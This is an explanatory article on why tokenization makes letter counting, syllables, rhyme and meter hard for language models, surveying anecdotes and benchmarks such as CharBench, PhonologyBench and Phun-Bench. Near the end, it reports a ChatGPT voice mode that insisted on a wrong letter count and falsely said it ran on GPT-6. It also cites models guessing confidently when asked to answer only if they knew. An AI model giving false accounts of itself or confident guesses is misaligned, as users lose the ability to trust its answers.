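# How AI assistants should handle letters, syllables, rhyme and meter, which tokenization hides from them

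## How tokenization hides letters and sounds from a language model

A large language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict how a text continues. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They can summarize a contract or write working software, yet for years they confidently gave wrong answers to questions a child could answer, such as how many r's a word contains, how many syllables a line has, or whether two words rhyme. These mistakes came partly from the form in which text reaches the model. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into chunks called tokens and replaces each chunk with a number. The model receives only these numbers, so it doesn't see the letters. It doesn't receive the sounds of the words either, because the text doesn't contain them.

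### From the question to the answer

In 2024, ChatGPT confidently answered "two" when asked "How many R's are in strawberry?" *LLMs can't see pixels or characters*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists the numbers that OpenAI's model GPT-4o receives in place of that question: 5299, 1991, 460, 885, 553, 306, 101830, 30. The first stands for "How", the second for " many" with the space before it, and 101830 for " strawberry", also with its space. A single number represents all ten letters of the word and doesn't show that three of them are r's.

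The numbers assigned to tokens mean nothing by themselves, as Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens To Agents*. If "cat" is 5847 and "dog" is 8392, the difference between the two has no meaning. The model uses each number to look up a row in a table, and the row is a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Karpathy and Turgutlu (2025), in *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer*, describe this table as having one row per token, with entries that training adjusts. Tokens that appear in similar contexts end up with similar rows, so " strawberry" should be close to " raspberry", since people write similar things about both. The row reflects a token's spelling only to the extent that spelling helped to predict text during training.

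The model's layers then update each vector with information from the tokens before it. At the end the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, write the probability of a whole answer as the product of these steps:

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_n \mid \text{question}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid \text{question},\, x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

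Here x₁ to xₙ are the tokens of the answer. If the model replies immediately with a number, it must get the whole count right in the single step that produces "2" or "3", without a sequence of letters to count through.

### Byte pair encoding

A tokenizer could use whole words or single letters as its units. New words keep appearing, and a model with a fixed word list cannot represent a name that is missing from it. Letters solve that problem but make every text long. Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, give the example of "The capital of Spain is Madrid", which has 25 letters but only six tokens in GPT-4o. GPT-4o can therefore write it in six rounds of prediction instead of 25, and each round takes computing time. A model can also take in only a limited number of units at once. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English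 token at about four characters, so a model that read letters would fit roughly a quarter as much text into the same space.

Subword tokenization is a compromise between using whole words and using single characters as tokens. Frequent words get their own token, and rarer words are split into several pieces. The most common way to choose the pieces is byte pair encoding, a file compression method from 1994. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted it to words in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) to help translation programs handle names and long German compounds, without considering rhymes or letter counts.

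The method starts from single characters and repeats one operation: find the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, and fuse it into a new unit. The sample code of Sennrich and colleagues runs on a tiny corpus in which "low" occurs 5 times, "lower" 2 times, "newest" 6 times and "widest" 3 times. Leaving aside the mark they add at the end of each word, the first merges go like this:

| Step | Pair merged | How often it occurs | The four words afterwards |
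|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | l o w, l o w e r, n e w e s t, w i d e s t |
| 1 | e + s | 6 + 3 = 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w es t, w i d es t |
| 2 | es + t | 6 + 3 = 9 | l o w, l o w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 3 | l + o | 5 + 2 = 7 | lo w, lo w e r, n e w est, w i d est |
| 4 | lo + w | 5 + 2 = 7 | low, low e r, n e w est, w i d est |

(At the first step "st" is just as frequent as "es". The code takes whichever pair it met first.)

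The tokenizer splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order. "Lowest" never occurs in the corpus, but the tokenizer splits it into "low" and "est". The method was designed to handle unseen words in this way. However, it also makes "low" a single unit with one number. The tokenizer's list of merges records how "low" was built from l, o and w, but the model never receives that list.

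The size of the vocabulary is the number of starting units plus the number of merges. Current tokenizers mostly start from bytes, the units in which computers store text, because there are only 256 possible bytes and every character in every script consists of one or more of them. An unaccented English letter is one byte. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens: 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and one special marker for the end of a text. Vocabularies have grown since. *LLM literacy series*, a set of teaching pages from the University of New Mexico, gives 100,277 tokens for GPT-4 and 200,019 for GPT-5. A larger vocabulary splits a text into fewer tokens because some of its tokens stand for more letters.

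Some models read bytes directly, but they had not become a practical alternative by October 2026, according to LMU Munich's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a university news report on new research into such models. Most language models still don't receive the individual letters of a word.

### How "strawberry" splits

GPT-4's tokenizer, which OpenAI publishes as cl100k_base, splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), a programmer's blog post, gives their token numbers as 496, 675 and 15717. To count the Rs from these numbers, a model must have learned that token 496 contains one r, token 675 none and token 15717 two, and must then add the counts.

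How a word is split into tokens depends on the tokenizer and on what is next to the word. In GPT-4o's newer tokenizer, " strawberry" with a space in front is the single token 101830, while "strawberry" without the space is three tokens. A word that follows an opening quotation mark has no space directly before it, so it can be split differently too. Capitals also matter, and OpenAI warns that "red", "Red" and " red" can all get different tokens. A user who retypes a question with slightly different punctuation may therefore be giving the model different tokens for the same word.

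Tokenizers split words according to how often strings of characters occur, not according to grammar. Conde and colleagues report that GPT-4o's tokenizer keeps "measurement" whole but divides "organizing" into "organ" and "izing". OpenAI's *How to count tokens with Tiktoken* shows "tiktoken", the name of the company's tokenizer program, split into "t", "ikt" and "oken".

The way words are split into tokens can also change between versions of a model. Anthropic said that the new tokenizer in Claude Opus 4.7 turns the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens as before (Willison, 2026). A spelling mistake that depends on one particular split may therefore disappear in the next release, and others may appear.

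### What a model can still learn about letters

Models can still learn some spelling, because training text contains many words spelled out with hyphens or spaces between the letters. In those spellings, each letter is usually its own token. If "strawberry" and "s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y" appear together often enough, a model can learn to produce one from the other.

Ordinary text also contains less obvious evidence of spelling. Readers of *LLMs can't see pixels or characters* pointed out that " STRAWBERRY" in capitals is four tokens in GPT-4o's tokenizer, and that even weak models can rewrite text in capitals. Such a model must have linked those four tokens to the single token 101830, and both to the three tokens of the version without a space. The shorter tokens also recur in many other words. The typo "strawbery" is split into different tokens again, but appears in sentences about the same fruit.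 Rhymes help a little too, since words that rhyme often end in the same letters. With enough of these clues, a model could work out the letters of token 101830 even if no text had listed them.

The corrected version of the essay says that GPT-4o cannot count the characters in its input, which seems right. The model could still answer the question correctly by drawing on any of several kinds of memorized fact. The essay originally said it could do so only by memorizing that token 101830 has three r's, but its author later withdrew that claim as too strong. *CHARBENCH* (Uzan and Pinter, 2026) cites earlier experiments that recovered spelling information from token vectors, one of which traced this information to the varied ways tokenizers split related strings.

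It is less clear how well this works for rare tokens. GPT-4o's vocabulary includes "riedenheit", a fragment of German words such as "Zufriedenheit" (contentment), which few people have had a reason to spell out. In the essay's tests, ChatGPT misspelled it when asked plainly for the spelling, got it right when asked to go letter by letter, and failed to write it backwards. Google's Gemini, whose tokenizer splits the same string into three tokens, spelled it correctly for another user. These few tries by forum users are too few to prove much, but they fit the idea that a model learns spellings as separate facts and can produce a spelling in one form but not in another.

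### Sounds were never in the text

An ordinary program can recover the letters of "strawberry" exactly from the user's message, but the message doesn't contain the pronunciation. Two readers of the LessWrong essay disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that tokenization is not the issue with rhyme, because the information "was never there in the first place", and gave the example of "read" and "bead", whose letters don't settle whether they rhyme. The other replied that even English spelling follows pronunciation to a considerable degree.

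Spelling narrows down a word's pronunciation but doesn't always settle it. Someone who sees "stroat" for the first time will pronounce it to rhyme with "boat", and will probably be right. But "read" rhymes with "bead" in the present tense and with "bed" in the past tense, and you need the rest of the sentence to know which is meant. "Though", "tough", "through" and "cough" all end in the same four letters, and no two of them rhyme. A byte-level model would receive every one of those letters and would still have to learn, word by word, how they sound.

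A language model could learn a good deal about how words sound from text. Rhymed verse pairs words by sound, dictionaries print phonetic spellings, and people write "thru" and "tho". Text probably contains less evidence about sound than about spelling, since every typo and capital letter bears on how a word is spelled, while few writers record how one sounds.

Tasks that depend on sound build on one another. A syllable is a unit of speech built around one vowel sound. "Straw" has one syllable and "berry" has two. Stress is the extra weight a speaker gives one syllable over its neighbours. It falls on the first syllable of the noun "record" and on the second syllable of the verb, although the letters are identical and the tokens can be too. Two words rhyme when they sound alike from the last stressed vowel to the end, as "tough" and "stuff" do. Meter is a regular pattern of stressed and unstressed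 syllables in a line of verse. The ten syllables of Shakespeare's "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" roughly alternate between unstressed and stressed, starting with unstressed.

You need a line's syllables to place its stresses, and its stresses to check its meter, so a mistake about pronunciation leads to mistakes in both. Token boundaries don't help a model find the syllables, since GPT-4's tokenizer splits the single syllable "straw" in two and keeps the two syllables of "berry" in one token. Syllable counts, unlike letter counts, also vary by accent. "Strawberry" always has three r's, but most Americans pronounce it with three syllables and British speakers often use only two.

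### Seeing, looking again and being sure

People who write about this often say that a model "can't see" letters, meaning that its input does not directly show the feature the task depends on. The phrase implies nothing about experience. One reader of the essay suggested a more useful comparison than blindness: a person who hears the question about "strawberry" spoken aloud and counts the letters from memory, without seeing them. A model likewise has to recall the spelling and then use it. Another reader noted that a person with a printed page can look harder at the word, whereas a model will not find the letters in token 101830 however long it processes it.

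The model can, however, write the letters out one by one in its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before its final answer. Each letter then becomes a token that the model can read back, so it no longer has to count them all in one step.

The model's other option is a tool call, a request to an outside program. A single line of Python is enough for letters, but sounds require something like a pronunciation dictionary, which covers only the words someone has entered.

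An assistant also has to recognize when a question calls for such measures, or at least for a warning to the user. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be correct. A model that is always certain but gets only three in four words right is badly calibrated, and its users can't tell which answers are wrong.

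## Letter errors in public tests and benchmarks

Most of the public evidence about letter mistakes consists of screenshots, which came first and made the problem famous. A few people have asked a model the same question many times, and since 2024 researchers have built benchmarks, which are large fixed sets of questions with known answers.

### Strawberry and blueberry

In late August 2024, people were posting screenshots of chatbots that found only two r's in "strawberry". *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, collected several. In an exchange from the magazine Inc., the user told ChatGPT that there were three and spelled out the word with a running count. ChatGPT replied that the user had "cleverly split up the word" and that there were still two. The novelist John Scalzi complained that a chatbot could accept the right number after some argument,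 then return to the wrong one in the same conversation. One reader of the blog reported correct answers for "raspberry" and "loganberry". Another got GPT-3.5 to raise its count from one r to seven, one at a time.

Conversations like these show that a mistake can happen and that correcting the model may not help. Few people post screenshots of a chatbot counting correctly, so these conversations can't be used to estimate how often the mistake happens.

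The answer can also change with the wording. Language Log's *The "Letter Equity Task Force"* (2024) asked ChatGPT for "instances of the letter R" in "strawberry", and by December 2024 it gave the right number. A reader replied that the shorter "How many Rs are in strawberry?" still produced "two". The same post asked for the number of e's in the first sentence of the Declaration of Independence. ChatGPT went word by word, miscounted the e's in 10 of the 71 words, and gave a total of 56, although its word counts added up to 55. It found the correct number, 50, on the second try by writing a short program.

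A single conversation also invites explanations that don't survive the next question. Language Log's *Grok (mis-)counting letters again* (2024) describes how Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, found 4 h's in that sentence, which has 27. A reader noticed that the question itself contained four lower-case h's, so perhaps Grok had counted the wrong sentence. That was a neat idea, but a more explicit version of the question produced 17. (Another reader, counting by hand, got 16.)

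The next famous word was "blueberry". OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a "PhD-level expert in any topic". The Journal's *OpenAI releases new ChatGPT version with 'PhD level' expertise* (2025) reported the next day that users who asked how many b's are in "blueberry" were being told three, when there are two. In the most widely shared exchange, posted by Kieran Healy, ChatGPT kept answering three despite repeated corrections.

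Healy also wrote the word in several ways, some of which split its letters into separate tokens, and the answer was still three. Tokenization didn't hide the letters in those versions, so it can't be the whole explanation. One possibility is that the conversation already contained several confident statements that there were three b's, and a model trained to continue text will often repeat them.

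It was also unclear which model people were using. ChatGPT used a router, a program that sent some questions to a slower reasoning model and others to a faster, weaker one. Altman said the router had been broken at the time and made GPT-5 look much less capable than it was.

### Asking the same question hundreds of times

The following week a programmer bypassed the router by querying ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Moonshot AI directly, with default settings and no further instructions. The programmer first asked each model 100 times how many r's are in "strawberry". Nine answered correctly every time, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes answered two and sometimes four.

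The next test, with 274 trials, was to count the b's in "blueberry". Most models were again right every time, but GPT-5 Chat, the conversational version of GPT-5, was wrong so often that the programmer checked the script for bugs and repeated the test through OpenAI's own interface, with equally poor results. The broken router may have caused more errors for the people posting screenshots, but GPT-5 Chat made these errors without the router involved.

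GPT-5 Chat's wrong answers came with explanations. In one it listed a third b "before the final part" of the word, and in another it misspelled the word so that it contained three. Many of its correct answers also began with "three", but the model then wrote out the letters, found two b's and changed its answer. Anthropic's Claude models wrote out the letters before giving a number, and got it right.

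Repeated trials can be used to estimate an error rate, while screenshots can't. If a model answers a question correctly 100 times out of 100, its true error rate on that question is probably below about 3%. With 274 correct answers out of 274, it is probably below about 1%. But the rate applies only to that question about that word. GPT-5 Chat had a perfect record on "strawberry" but did much worse on "blueberry".

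Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, ran a smaller test that let models decline to answer. They asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and told the model to say just the number "if you know". The correct answer is 1. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with answers as high as 6 and 7.

The prompt also asked for no commentary, which probably made the task harder because the models couldn't spell the word out first. But DeepSeek-V3 guessed in all ten trials even though the prompt asked for a number only if it knew the answer, and the ban on commentary doesn't explain that. Kalai and colleagues blame training and scoring that reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Ten trials on one word is a small sample, but it is enough to show that adding "if you know" didn't prevent confident wrong answers.

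### Memorized answers

The most likely reason a model would be perfect on "strawberry" but very poor on "blueberry" is that the strawberry question had become famous. Since 2024, many web pages have discussed it, usually with the correct answer, and newer models train on those pages. Companies may also have deliberately added it to their training data. A model can then recall "three" as it recalls the capital of France, without working out the letters in the word.

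Events in April 2026 fit this explanation well. ChatGPT's official account announced that it could "at long last" count the r's in "strawberry". Users promptly tried "cranberry", which also has three, and one user got the answer "one". TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 was right about "strawberry" but found two r's in "cranberry". TechRadar suspected a fix for specific words, though a model trained on many discussions of the r's in "strawberry" would behave the same way.

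A good way to test for memorization is to change the word so that the memorized answer becomes wrong. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows a handful of such attempts from November 2025. Leading models by then answered the original question correctly, but Gemini failed when "strawberry" was misspelled with an extra r and a confusing parenthesis was added. These attempts were meant to trip the models up, so they show that a weakness exists but don't measure how large it is.

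A correct count of the r's in "strawberry" doesn't prove that a model memorized the answer. The software company Opper asked GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Fable 5, and all four answered three. Claude Fable 5 added that the question was a well-known test that other models had failed, so its training data evidently covered the test. But it also spelled the word out and listed the r's as the third, eighth and ninth letters, which would have produced the right answer even without memorization.

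Models can get even a well-known letter-counting question wrong. Dataconomy (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 still counted two r's in "strawberry", while six other assistants said three, including Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models. Pages that make fun of the mistake repeat the wrong answer along with the right one, and a model may have learned some of each.

This makes "strawberry" nearly useless for measuring letter counting. A test needs many words, most of them words that nobody has written about as letter-counting examples.

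### Ten thousand words

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, drew 10,000 words at random from a list of about a third of a million. They asked eight models to make a table of how often each letter occurs in each word. The prompt included one worked example, for the word "strawberry". A word counted as an error if the count for any letter was wrong.

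The best model, GPT-4o, failed on 17% of the words. Most of the others failed on more than half, and the four models with 7 to 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) failed on 63% to 74%. These rates are for whole words, so a model could get most of the letters in a word right and still fail on it.

Fu and colleagues then looked for properties of words that correlated with errors. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relation. They measured repetition as the number of letters in a word minus the number of different letters. "Unbelievable" has 12 letters, 8 of them different, so it scores 4.

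| Property of the word | Correlation with errors, range over eight models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated letters | 0.45 to 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 | 0.44 |
| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Frequency of the word | −0.05 to 0.02 | −0.05 |

Repeated letters were the best predictor of errors in every model. The number of tokens predicted errors only weakly, and word frequency made practically no difference. This is surprising, since one would expect fewer letter errors on a common word like "strawberry" than on a rare one.

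The models seldom reported a letter that wasn't in the word, and they mostly did well on letters that occur once. Errors rose steeply for letters that occur twice or more, which the models usually undercounted. Fu and colleagues concluded that the models can recognize letters but can't count them.

### Counting letters and finding them

Uzan and Pinter's benchmark CharBench is larger and also includes questions about where a letter is in a string. They drew 175,000 strings of 4 to 10 characters from a collection of ordinary text, 25,000 of each length, and turned them into four kinds of question. Seven models had to answer with only a number.

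| Task | Example | Answer | Average of seven models | GPT-4o | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | s in "mississippi" | 4 | 77% | 89% | 72% |
| Count different letters | "balloon" | 5 | 48% | 66% | 31% |
| Find first occurrence | e in "cheese", starting from 0 | 2 | 44% | 65% | 21% |
| Find last occurrence | n in "cinnamon", starting from 0 | 7 | 32% | 63% | 16% |

The question that made these models notorious was the easiest of the four. On average, models answered it correctly about three times in four, but correctly located a letter's last occurrence only about one time in three. A user is more likely to run into the second kind of problem without noticing, for instance when asking for crossword words with a certain fifth letter.

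Uzan and Pinter also calculated how correctness varied with the properties of each word, using Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. When models counted one letter, correctness correlated most strongly with the true count (−0.31 on average over the models), then with the length of the word (−0.21), and hardly at all with the number of tokens (−0.05). Even the true count accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in correctness.

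The results for finding letters were different. GPT-4o's mistakes were most closely associated with the length of the token containing the letter (−0.25 for the first occurrence and −0.26 for the last), and letters in longer tokens were harder to locate. The pattern was less clear when averaged over all seven models, and for the last occurrence, word length mattered slightly more than token length.

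### Right by default

Most letters in a short English word occur only once, so a model that always answered "one" would score well on any counting test made up mainly of such cases. It would also seem to recognize letters perfectly and to have trouble only with repeated ones.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models, including versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, on questions where random guessing would be right 33% of the time. The models did little better than that. Gemma and Qwen gave the same number, typically 1, for nearly every word.

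The same habit may explain an odd result in CharBench. Mistral-7B beat Llama-3.3-70B, a model ten times its size, by ten points on counting occurrences of a single letter, but lost to it on the other three tasks. Mistral-7B's accuracy also fell faster than any other model's as the true count rose (−0.53). We would expect this drop if the model mostly answered "one", but Uzan and Pinter don't report how often it gave that answer.

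Fu and colleagues also raise the possibility that models favor the answers "zero" and "one" because most letters occur either once or not at all in a given word, so models may have encountered those answers most often. If so, good results on letters that occur once are weaker evidence of spelling knowledge than they look, because answering "one" correctly requires only detecting that the letter is in the word.

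### What the weak correlations can't settle

Fu and colleagues concluded that tokenization "is not the main problem" in counting letters, partly because the number of tokens predicted errors poorly. As further evidence, they looked at letters that occur exactly twice in a word and found similar error rates whether the two were in the same token or in different tokens. When they are in different tokens, each token contains the letter only once, and the models seemed to recognize single letters well, so the errors should come from adding the two counts.

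Every word in these experiments was tokenized. The number of tokens measures how finely a word was cut, but the claim about tokenization is that models would do better if they received letters. Neither study included trials in which they did, so neither can rule out tokenization as a cause, just as a study of smokers alone can't show that smoking is harmless. Uzan and Pinter deliberately left the words unchanged, because putting spaces or other marks between letters makes the text longer and unlike what models were trained on. That is a reasonable choice, but the comparison then has to come from experiments that do change the tokens.

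The number of tokens is also a poor measure of how well the letters are hidden. When a word is split into a few pieces, the model has to combine the spellings of those pieces, but when it is split into single letters, none of them are hidden. Accuracy could therefore fall and then rise as the number of tokens grows, and a correlation that measures a steady trend would be close to zero. Words with many tokens also tend to be long or unusual, which makes them harder for other reasons.

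The argument about adding one and one has a similar gap. In both cases that Fu and colleagues compared, the model received tokens and had to recall the letters. It may have learned that "strawberry" contains r without learning which r's belong to which token. Similar error rates would then reflect the same missing information in both cases.

An inability to count is unlikely, on its own, to explain why models miscount letters that appear only two or three times in a word. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models rows of identical items, such as the letter a separated by commas, and asked how many there were. The typical model was reliable up to about 50 items and the best up to 627. Older models weren't dramatically worse, since the median rose only 1.6-fold across release years. The separator mattered a lot. One model managed 89 items with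 commas but only 19 with section signs, though 19 is still far more than the three r's in "strawberry". These results don't prove that hidden letters cause the errors, because picking r's out from among other letters is harder than counting a row of a's.

The finding about word frequency has also led others to doubt that tokenization explains these errors. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, points out that "strawberry" is a common word, so its tokens should appear often in any model's training data, however the word is split. This is a good objection to the idea that models fail because the tokens are too rare in training, and Fu and colleagues' data support it. But a model can learn to use a token well without learning its spelling well, since most sentences don't depend on the spelling.

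CharBench does offer some evidence that tokenization makes letters harder to locate, since it links longer tokens to more mistakes. By the end of 2025, tokenization's effect on locating letters was visible, but its effect on counting them was still an open question.

### Models of 2026

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and the other models in those two studies were released in 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are out of date. Newer benchmark results exist, but mostly for small and medium-sized models.

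The most informative public test is *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, October 2026). It tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen 3.6 and Gemma 4, on tasks such as giving the length of a word or identifying whether it contains a certain letter. Each English word was paired with a random string of the same length. Several models were close to perfect at detecting whether a letter was present, and larger models were much better at giving word length. Given four worked examples, the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 got 70% of the lengths right, the 9-billion version 88% and the 27-billion version 96%.

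Without worked examples and with reasoning switched off, the models gave the correct length for 97.7% of English words that were a single token, but only 46.2% of those with six or more tokens. With reasoning on, accuracy still fell, from 100% to 75%. Larni and colleagues attribute the fall to tokens that cover several letters. For example, Gemma 4 counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has 10 and is split into the tokens "unde", "cl" and "ared". The figures alone don't establish this, because words with six or more tokens are also long, and the letters in long words are harder to count anyway.

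The random strings are better evidence. Tokenizers split them into tokens averaging 1.9 characters, compared with 3.2 for English words. If familiarity were the explanation, the English words should have been easier. Larni and colleagues made 197 comparisons across their models and tasks and found a clear difference in 25. The random strings were easier in 23 of those, which is hard to explain unless longer tokens make letters harder for models to access. The other 172 comparisons showed no clear difference.

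As in CharBench, models had trouble finding text by position. The best model succeeded 6.75% of the time when asked to copy the characters between two given positions in a text of 200 to 500 words.

Larni and colleagues didn't test the largest models or any closed ones. For the assistants that most people use, the public evidence from 2026 is still largely anecdotal, but it shows that letter mistakes had not disappeared. In May, Google's AI Overview, the generated answer above the search results, counted two p's in "Google". The reporter for PC Gamer's *'There are two 'P's in the word Google'* got the same answer, and another that counted one r in "enigmatic" but then spelled the word correctly, without an r. Google said that it was working on a fix. Both mistakes added letters that weren't in the word, which models rarely did in the older benchmarks. In June, Yank-Jacobs reported that ChatGPT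 had miscounted the n's in the days of the week.

In September a video spread in which ChatGPT's voice mode counted three e's in "seventeen", which has four. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes how it insisted on three each time the user objected, even after spelling the word out letter by letter, so the error was no longer a matter of not knowing the spelling.

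The voice mode had also told the user it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that it was using an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger model but hadn't done so here. When the user asked why an objection didn't trigger a second look by the stronger model, the employee called that a "good point".

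## How well models handle syllables, rhyme and meter

Pronunciation varies between speakers, so a test of syllables, rhyme or meter can mark a reasonable answer wrong. This makes it harder to measure exactly how often models fail, but many of their errors are too large for differences in pronunciation to explain.

### A short line with three possible counts

The line "The fire had burned in every room" shows the problem.

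| | The | fire | had | burned | in | every | room | Whole line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written vowels (a, e, i, o, u) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 |
| Syllables | 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 or 3 | 1 | 8 to 10 |
| Stress in the shortest reading | weak | strong | weak | strong | weak | strong, weak | strong | 4 strong |

The spelling can be misleading. "Burned" has two written vowels but only one syllable, although the same ending adds a syllable in "wanted". The two o's in "room" spell a single sound. Speakers also pronounce two of the words differently. Some people say "fire" as one syllable, and others say it as two, so that it rhymes with "higher". "Every" usually has two syllables in conversation but can have three in careful speech. The line can therefore have eight, nine or ten syllables.

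In the eight-syllable reading, weak and strong syllables alternate: the FIRE had BURNED in EV-ry ROOM. A reader who expects that meter will choose the short pronunciations of "fire" and "every" because they fit. Scansion, or marking a line's stressed and unstressed syllables, therefore involves using the words to find the meter and the meter to choose between pronunciations, so looking up each word and adding up the results isn't enough.

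### PhonologyBench

The first broad English test of these skills came out in 2024. Suvarna, Khandelwal and Peng (2024), in *PhonologyBench*, gave six models three tasks: writing the pronunciation of about 3,000 words in phonetic symbols, counting the syllables in about 1,000 sentences, and giving five rhymes for each of about 300 words. The two best models got these scores:

| Task | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Comparison |
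|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation, common words | 52.7% | 51.9% | 62.4% (pronunciation software) |
| Pronunciation, rare words | 40.2% | 38.1% | 52.8% (pronunciation software) |
| Syllables in a sentence | 55.3% | 23.3% | 90.0% (one person) |
| Rhymes, common words | 62.4% | 69.1% | 86.4% (two people) |
| Rhymes, rare words | 39.6% | 46.1% | 60.4% (two people) |

A model that did well on one task didn't necessarily do well on the others. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet were about equal on pronunciation, but Claude 3 Sonnet counted syllables correctly more than twice as often. The three open models counted syllables correctly for about 7% of the sentences, while counting the written vowels would have been correct for 12%.

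Suvarna and colleagues took the correct syllable counts from a program that converts spelling into pronunciation. It counts 16 syllables in "She meets him randomly in the woods at his family's cabin", including three in "family's", which many people pronounce with two. The counts of the person in the comparison matched the program's on 90% of sentences, and some of the mismatches may reflect a different pronunciation rather than a mistake. This makes scores near 90% hard to interpret, but the models scored far lower.

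Llama 2 miscounted the syllables in the same sentence, and no accent explains its errors. It gave "meets" and "woods" two syllables each and "cabin" one. Its counts for the individual words happened to add up to 16, but it answered 11, which is the number of words in the sentence.

The models were generally more accurate on six-word sentences than on thirteen-word ones. Some of this gap is arithmetic, because one wrong word usually makes the total wrong. If a model gets each word right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get about 74% of six-word sentences right (0.95⁶) but only 51% of thirteen-word sentences (0.95¹³). Accuracy also varied with the number of clauses. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 24% on sentences with one clause to 15% on sentences with several, while Claude 3 Sonnet's rose from 53% to 65%.

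A year later, Jang, Ahn and Shin (2025) ran the benchmark on 12 models in *P-CoT*. With the original prompts, GPT-4o got 20.8% of the syllable counts right and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 20.2%, far below the older Claude 3 Sonnet. Anthropic's newer model is unlikely to have learned less about syllables. In the sample answers that Suvarna and colleagues print, Claude 3 Sonnet counts word by word, and a model that gives the total immediately will probably do worse. Jang and colleagues also tried a prompt that led the model through each word's vowel sounds, which raised Claude 3.5 Haiku's score from 21% to 57% but hardly changed GPT-4o's.

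Without that help, about a third of the answers were off by four syllables or more, far more than differences in pronunciation can explain. Even one extra syllable breaks the form of a haiku, and errors this large would also distort readability scores. The Flesch reading-ease formula subtracts 84.6 times the average number of syllables per word, so four extra syllables in a twelve-word sentence lower its score by 28 points, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 100.

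In rhyming, by contrast, GPT-4o with the guided prompt did about as well on common words as the people in the original study, giving correct rhymes 86.0% of the time compared with their 86.4%. All these models are from 2024 or earlier, and comparable English results for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find.

### Phun-Bench and the sounds of Chinese characters

A model may score well on a rhyming task without being able to compare sounds. Asked for words that rhyme with "education", it can answer "circulation" and "reputation" because it has memorized lists of rhymes, or because the words end in the same letters. In *Phun-Bench*, Yue, Shen and Lu (2026) tried to rule out both shortcuts by testing models in Chinese. A Chinese character normally stands for one syllable but doesn't spell it out, so two characters can sound identical and look nothing alike.

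Yue and colleagues first checked whether models know how individual Chinese characters sound by asking for their pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters. GPT-4o got every frequently used character right and 99% of the less frequent ones, while native speakers got 98% and 72%. Not knowing the pronunciations therefore can't explain a model's failures on the later tasks.

In one of those tasks, the model had to recover well-known four-character idioms after Yue and colleagues replaced every character with another that sounds the same. For example, *rén jié dì líng*, which praises a place for its remarkable people, becomes the meaningless sequence "benevolence", "cut off", "emperor", "listen". In another task, the model had to write a sentence that rhymed with a given line from a song. In the harder version, each of the last two syllables had to rhyme with the corresponding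 syllable in the lyric.

| Model | Recover the idiom | Single rhyme | Double rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 83% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66% | 82% | 8% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 81% | 83% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 98% | 97% | 85% |

Native speakers recovered nearly all the idioms, but GPT-4o recovered only 62% when it had to go straight from the altered characters to the correct ones. It could convert the altered idioms into pinyin 99.6% of the time and pinyin into the right idiom 94.6% of the time, so doing one after the other should succeed about 94% of the time. GPT-4o had the pronunciation information it needed but often didn't connect the two sets of characters unless it wrote out the pinyin in between.

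Reasoning also seems to help with double rhymes. DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 from the same base model, and R1, the reasoning model, succeeded ten times as often. But reasoning doesn't always help. With reasoning on, the small model Qwen3-8B fell from 40% to 13% on single rhymes because it tended to get stuck repeating characters or sentences.

The reasoning models' remaining mistakes were mainly of two kinds. Sometimes they misidentified the last or second-to-last character, much as models misplace letters in English words. At other times they put a syllable in the wrong rhyme group. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 rhymed *qù* with *gǔ*. Pinyin is designed to show pronunciation, but it misled the model here because it writes two different vowels as u.

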